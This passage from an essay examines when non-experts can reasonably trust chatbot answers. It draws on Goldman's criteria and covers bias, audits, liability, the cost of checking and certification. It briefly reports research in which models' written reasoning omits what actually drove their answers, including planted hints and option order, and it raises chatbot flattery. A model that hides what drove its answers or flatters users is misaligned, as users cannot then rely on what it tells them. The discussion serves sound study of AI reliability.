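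Two chatbots that search the web may read the same page. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), researchers put wrong figures into the documents a model was using to answer financial questions. Five answers from the model agreed with one another as much as before, but their accuracy fell to zero. If two chatbots link to the same article about a new drug, the user has only one source for their answers.

### Whether the model's reasons help

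If a novice can follow an argument herself, she no longer needs to rely on the speaker. The same is true when the speaker is a model. If a model adds up a restaurant bill and shows the arithmetic, anyone can check it, and it doesn't matter how the model really arrived at the total.

Goldman suggests that a person who can't follow an argument can still notice how well the speaker answers objections. This is a poor way to judge a model, because a model can usually produce a fluent reply to any objection, whether or not its answer is right.

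A model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer, so a user can't rely on it to find a bad step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites research in which changing the order of multiple-choice options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%, though their stated reasoning never mentioned the order. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason do better than others, but in one study they acknowledged relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time.

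*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem takes more computation. So a user can probably learn more about how the model reached its answer from the steps of a long tax calculation than from a paragraph explaining why a headache sounds like a migraine.

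A better test is to change the question and see how the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a model that misread a short piece of code with two inputs named "max" and "min". The model got the range of possible results wrong in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 tries, so the names had misled it. Three specialized tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict which changes would affect the answer.

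The woman with the headache can do something similar in a new chat. If she leaves out that she hopes to stay home, the answer should stay the same. If she adds a stiff neck and a fever, it should become more urgent. She can also ask about opposite claims separately. If the model accepts both "this is probably dangerous" and "this is probably harmless", she can notice the contradiction without medical knowledge. Among the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, Gorbett and colleagues found such a contradiction in between 30% and 78%. Because the rest came without one, passing this test is weak evidence that an answer is right.

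### Who gains from the answer

Goldman thinks a novice should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one if she has no other evidence. One of his examples of a biased expert is a witness who regularly works for the defense in lawsuits and needs to keep a reputation for strong testimony. AI companies already have an interest in pleasing their users, and advertising adds an interest in answers that favor advertisers. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and said the ads would not influence its answers. A user can't verify this from one conversation, but outside testers could compare how often ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products before and after the ads begin.

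Governments also pressure companies over what their models say. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, which gives companies a commercial reason to match the administration's idea of neutrality. These pressures are a reason to be careful about deferring to a model on political questions, but much less of a reason on questions about, for example, headaches.

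Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect. Flattery could be such a bias among chatbots. If five of them tell a man that he was right to quit his job, they may all be telling him what he wants to hear. Agreement between sources with opposed interests is more useful. If a Chinese model and an American one give the same account of a trade dispute, political pressure is a less likely explanation than it would be if both models came from the same country.

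Bell compares gaps in a model's training data to an expert's bias. Users are unlikely to find these gaps because companies seldom disclose this data.

### Audits, approval and liability

Goldman counts credentials as a kind of agreement among experts, since a medical degree means other doctors examined someone and found that she had mastered the basic facts and methods. Models can also pass medical exams, but the same result means less for a model because a medical student also has to examine patients under supervision.

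As of late 2026, outside evaluators of the leading AI companies mostly study whether a model could be dangerous, for example by helping hackers, and whether the company can control it. A model could pass their audits and still give bad advice about headaches.

Medical-device approval is more relevant because it covers a particular use. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration authorizes software for a stated use, such as marking possible polyps during a colonoscopy. A doctor who uses it this way knows that a regulator has looked at evidence for that use. A general chatbot usually falls outside this process if its company doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people use it that way. The woman should ask what the approval covers before relying on a claim that a product is "approved".

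Liability is also some evidence of quality, because it gives a company a reason to test its product. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information about fares that its website's chatbot had given. A European Union directive is due to make producers liable for defective software, including AI, that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. In the US, courts are still working out when a company is liable for what its chatbot writes.

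Even when a company is clearly liable for its chatbot's mistakes, that is weaker evidence of the chatbot's reliability than a good test. An injured person has to notice the harm, connect it to the chatbot's answer and afford to sue, so the company may expect to pay for only a few mistakes. Liability is most informative when a business accepts it for a particular service, as an airline does for the fares it quotes.

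### When a check is worth its cost

However good the evidence, some answers will be wrong, so a user still has to decide which ones to check. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an answer about taxes has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and a mistake would cost $10,000. The check is then worth up to

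0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400,

which could pay for an hour with an accountant. If the mistake would cost only $20, the check is worth 80 cents, or perhaps a quick look at a link.

The relevant error rate is the one for the kind of question being asked. A model might be wrong on 1% of tax questions overall but on 40% of those about rules that changed last month. Based on the overall rate, the $10,000 check would seem to be worth $80, so the user would not pay an accountant $200 for it. For a question about a new rule, the check is worth $3,200.

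A more independent check is more likely to catch an error. In the *FinVeriQA* tests, when all the evidence contained wrong figures, comparing the answers with the same documents flagged only 35% of the wrong answers, while comparing them with an independent source flagged 77%. In the earlier example with shared errors, a second model would disagree with 40% of the first model's mistakes, so it would be half as useful as a check that caught 80%. The first model would also be right in half of the disagreements, so the user should count the effort of consulting a third source to find out which ones.

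People can't easily put a price on their health, but the rule still shows which factors matter. Suppose the woman treats a missed hemorrhage as a loss of $1 million. If the chance that "it can wait" is wrong is 1 in 10,000, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth $80, enough to justify a call to a nurse. If the chance is 1 in 100, the check is worth $8,000, enough to justify a trip to the emergency room. Sudden, very severe pain can raise the chance from the first figure to the second. If she has one of the danger signs that NHS inform lists, she should get emergency care without waiting for a model to recommend it.

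### Four cases compared

The grounds for deference differ greatly between subjects, even when the same model answers.

| Case | What grounds deference | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checked by software | The software has verified every step | The formal statement differs from the claim the user cares about, or the proof assumes something unproved |
| A stable textbook fact | Models' record on heavily covered facts, and many older sources | A reference work disagrees, or the fact has changed |
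| A personal medical decision | Tests with patients like this one, and a full description of the case | A danger sign, a missing fact, or an answer that shifts with the wording |
| A recent local fact | A current page from whoever decides the matter | No such page, an old date, or a page that does not support the answer |

When a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, the user hardly has to trust the model. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, and it applies the same check whoever wrote the proof. If Lean accepts it, a person who can't follow the proof is still warranted in believing the theorem. But somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean's language, and Lean can't check whether the translation matches what people meant. A mathematician should read the translated statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and the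 list of assumptions that Lean can print.

For a textbook fact, such as which side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, a user can rely on the model's general record. The answer is in thousands of texts, many of them older than chatbots, and checking it isn't worth her time. The main danger is that a fact she thinks is stable has changed. Davidson and colleagues trained small models on invented facts, then on updated versions. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but they still confirmed the old one as true. Asking "What is the recommended dose?" is therefore safer than asking "Is the recommended dose still 50 milligrams?"

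A medical decision depends on facts about one person, so even an excellent record on written cases is not enough to justify deferring to the model. The woman's best grounds for deferring would be a fair trial of the same model with ordinary people who have headaches. Without one, she can reasonably ask the model which danger signs to look for, then check for them herself. The decision may also depend on her values, such as how much risk she would accept to avoid a night in the hospital, which a test of the model's accuracy can't determine.

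A model's general record may help least with the recent local fact, even though it looks the easiest of the four. Suppose a voter asks whether her polling place has moved. Hardly anyone has written about it, and the little text that exists may be out of date or deliberately false. She could settle the question in a minute by reading the county's election page, and she would then be relying on the county instead of the model.

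### Who should check when users cannot

A society can afford many checks that are too expensive for one person. In the example with the $20 mistake, a check is worth at most 80 cents to each person. But if a million people ask the same kind of question, preventing 80% of their errors is worth $800,000. An evaluator could spend $100,000 on testing, and the company could then correct the answers or warn users about them.

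Independent evaluators are best placed to measure a model's accuracy, if they publish results for each kind of question and repeat the tests when the model changes. They should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train a model on the answers. The tests should also include real users.

Professional bodies know which mistakes are dangerous. An association of neurologists could write the headache cases and decide what counts as a missed emergency, which a software company can't do well by itself. But its members may lose work to chatbots, so they have an interest in setting a standard that no model can meet. That problem would be smaller if they graded answers without knowing whether a doctor or a model wrote them.

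Publishers and public offices can maintain the pages that models' answers depend on. Clear dates, visible corrections and links to the original evidence help both readers and models that search the web.

One objection to certification is that a user who couldn't judge the model now has to judge the evaluator instead, and then perhaps whoever accredits the evaluator.

The objection is right that the user still has to trust somebody. But she already does this with doctors, and moving the trust can improve her position. Suppose that half of all medical chatbots are good enough to rely on. If a certifier approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, the share of approved chatbots that are good is

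0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

If the certifier approves 90% of both good and bad chatbots, the share of good ones among those approved stays at 50%, so the certificate doesn't help a person identify a good chatbot. The certifier must be more likely to approve a good chatbot than a bad one, which is the same condition Goldman sets for a useful second opinion.

A layperson can find some evidence about whether to trust a test of a medical model without knowing any medicine. She can look up who paid for the test, whether the certifier has ever refused anyone, and whether it published its method before it saw the results. Journalists and rival companies can repeat a published test and report if it fails. Hardwig's chain of people relying on one another then ends with people who have examined the evidence, which it does not do when nobody has tested a chatbot on the user's kind of question.
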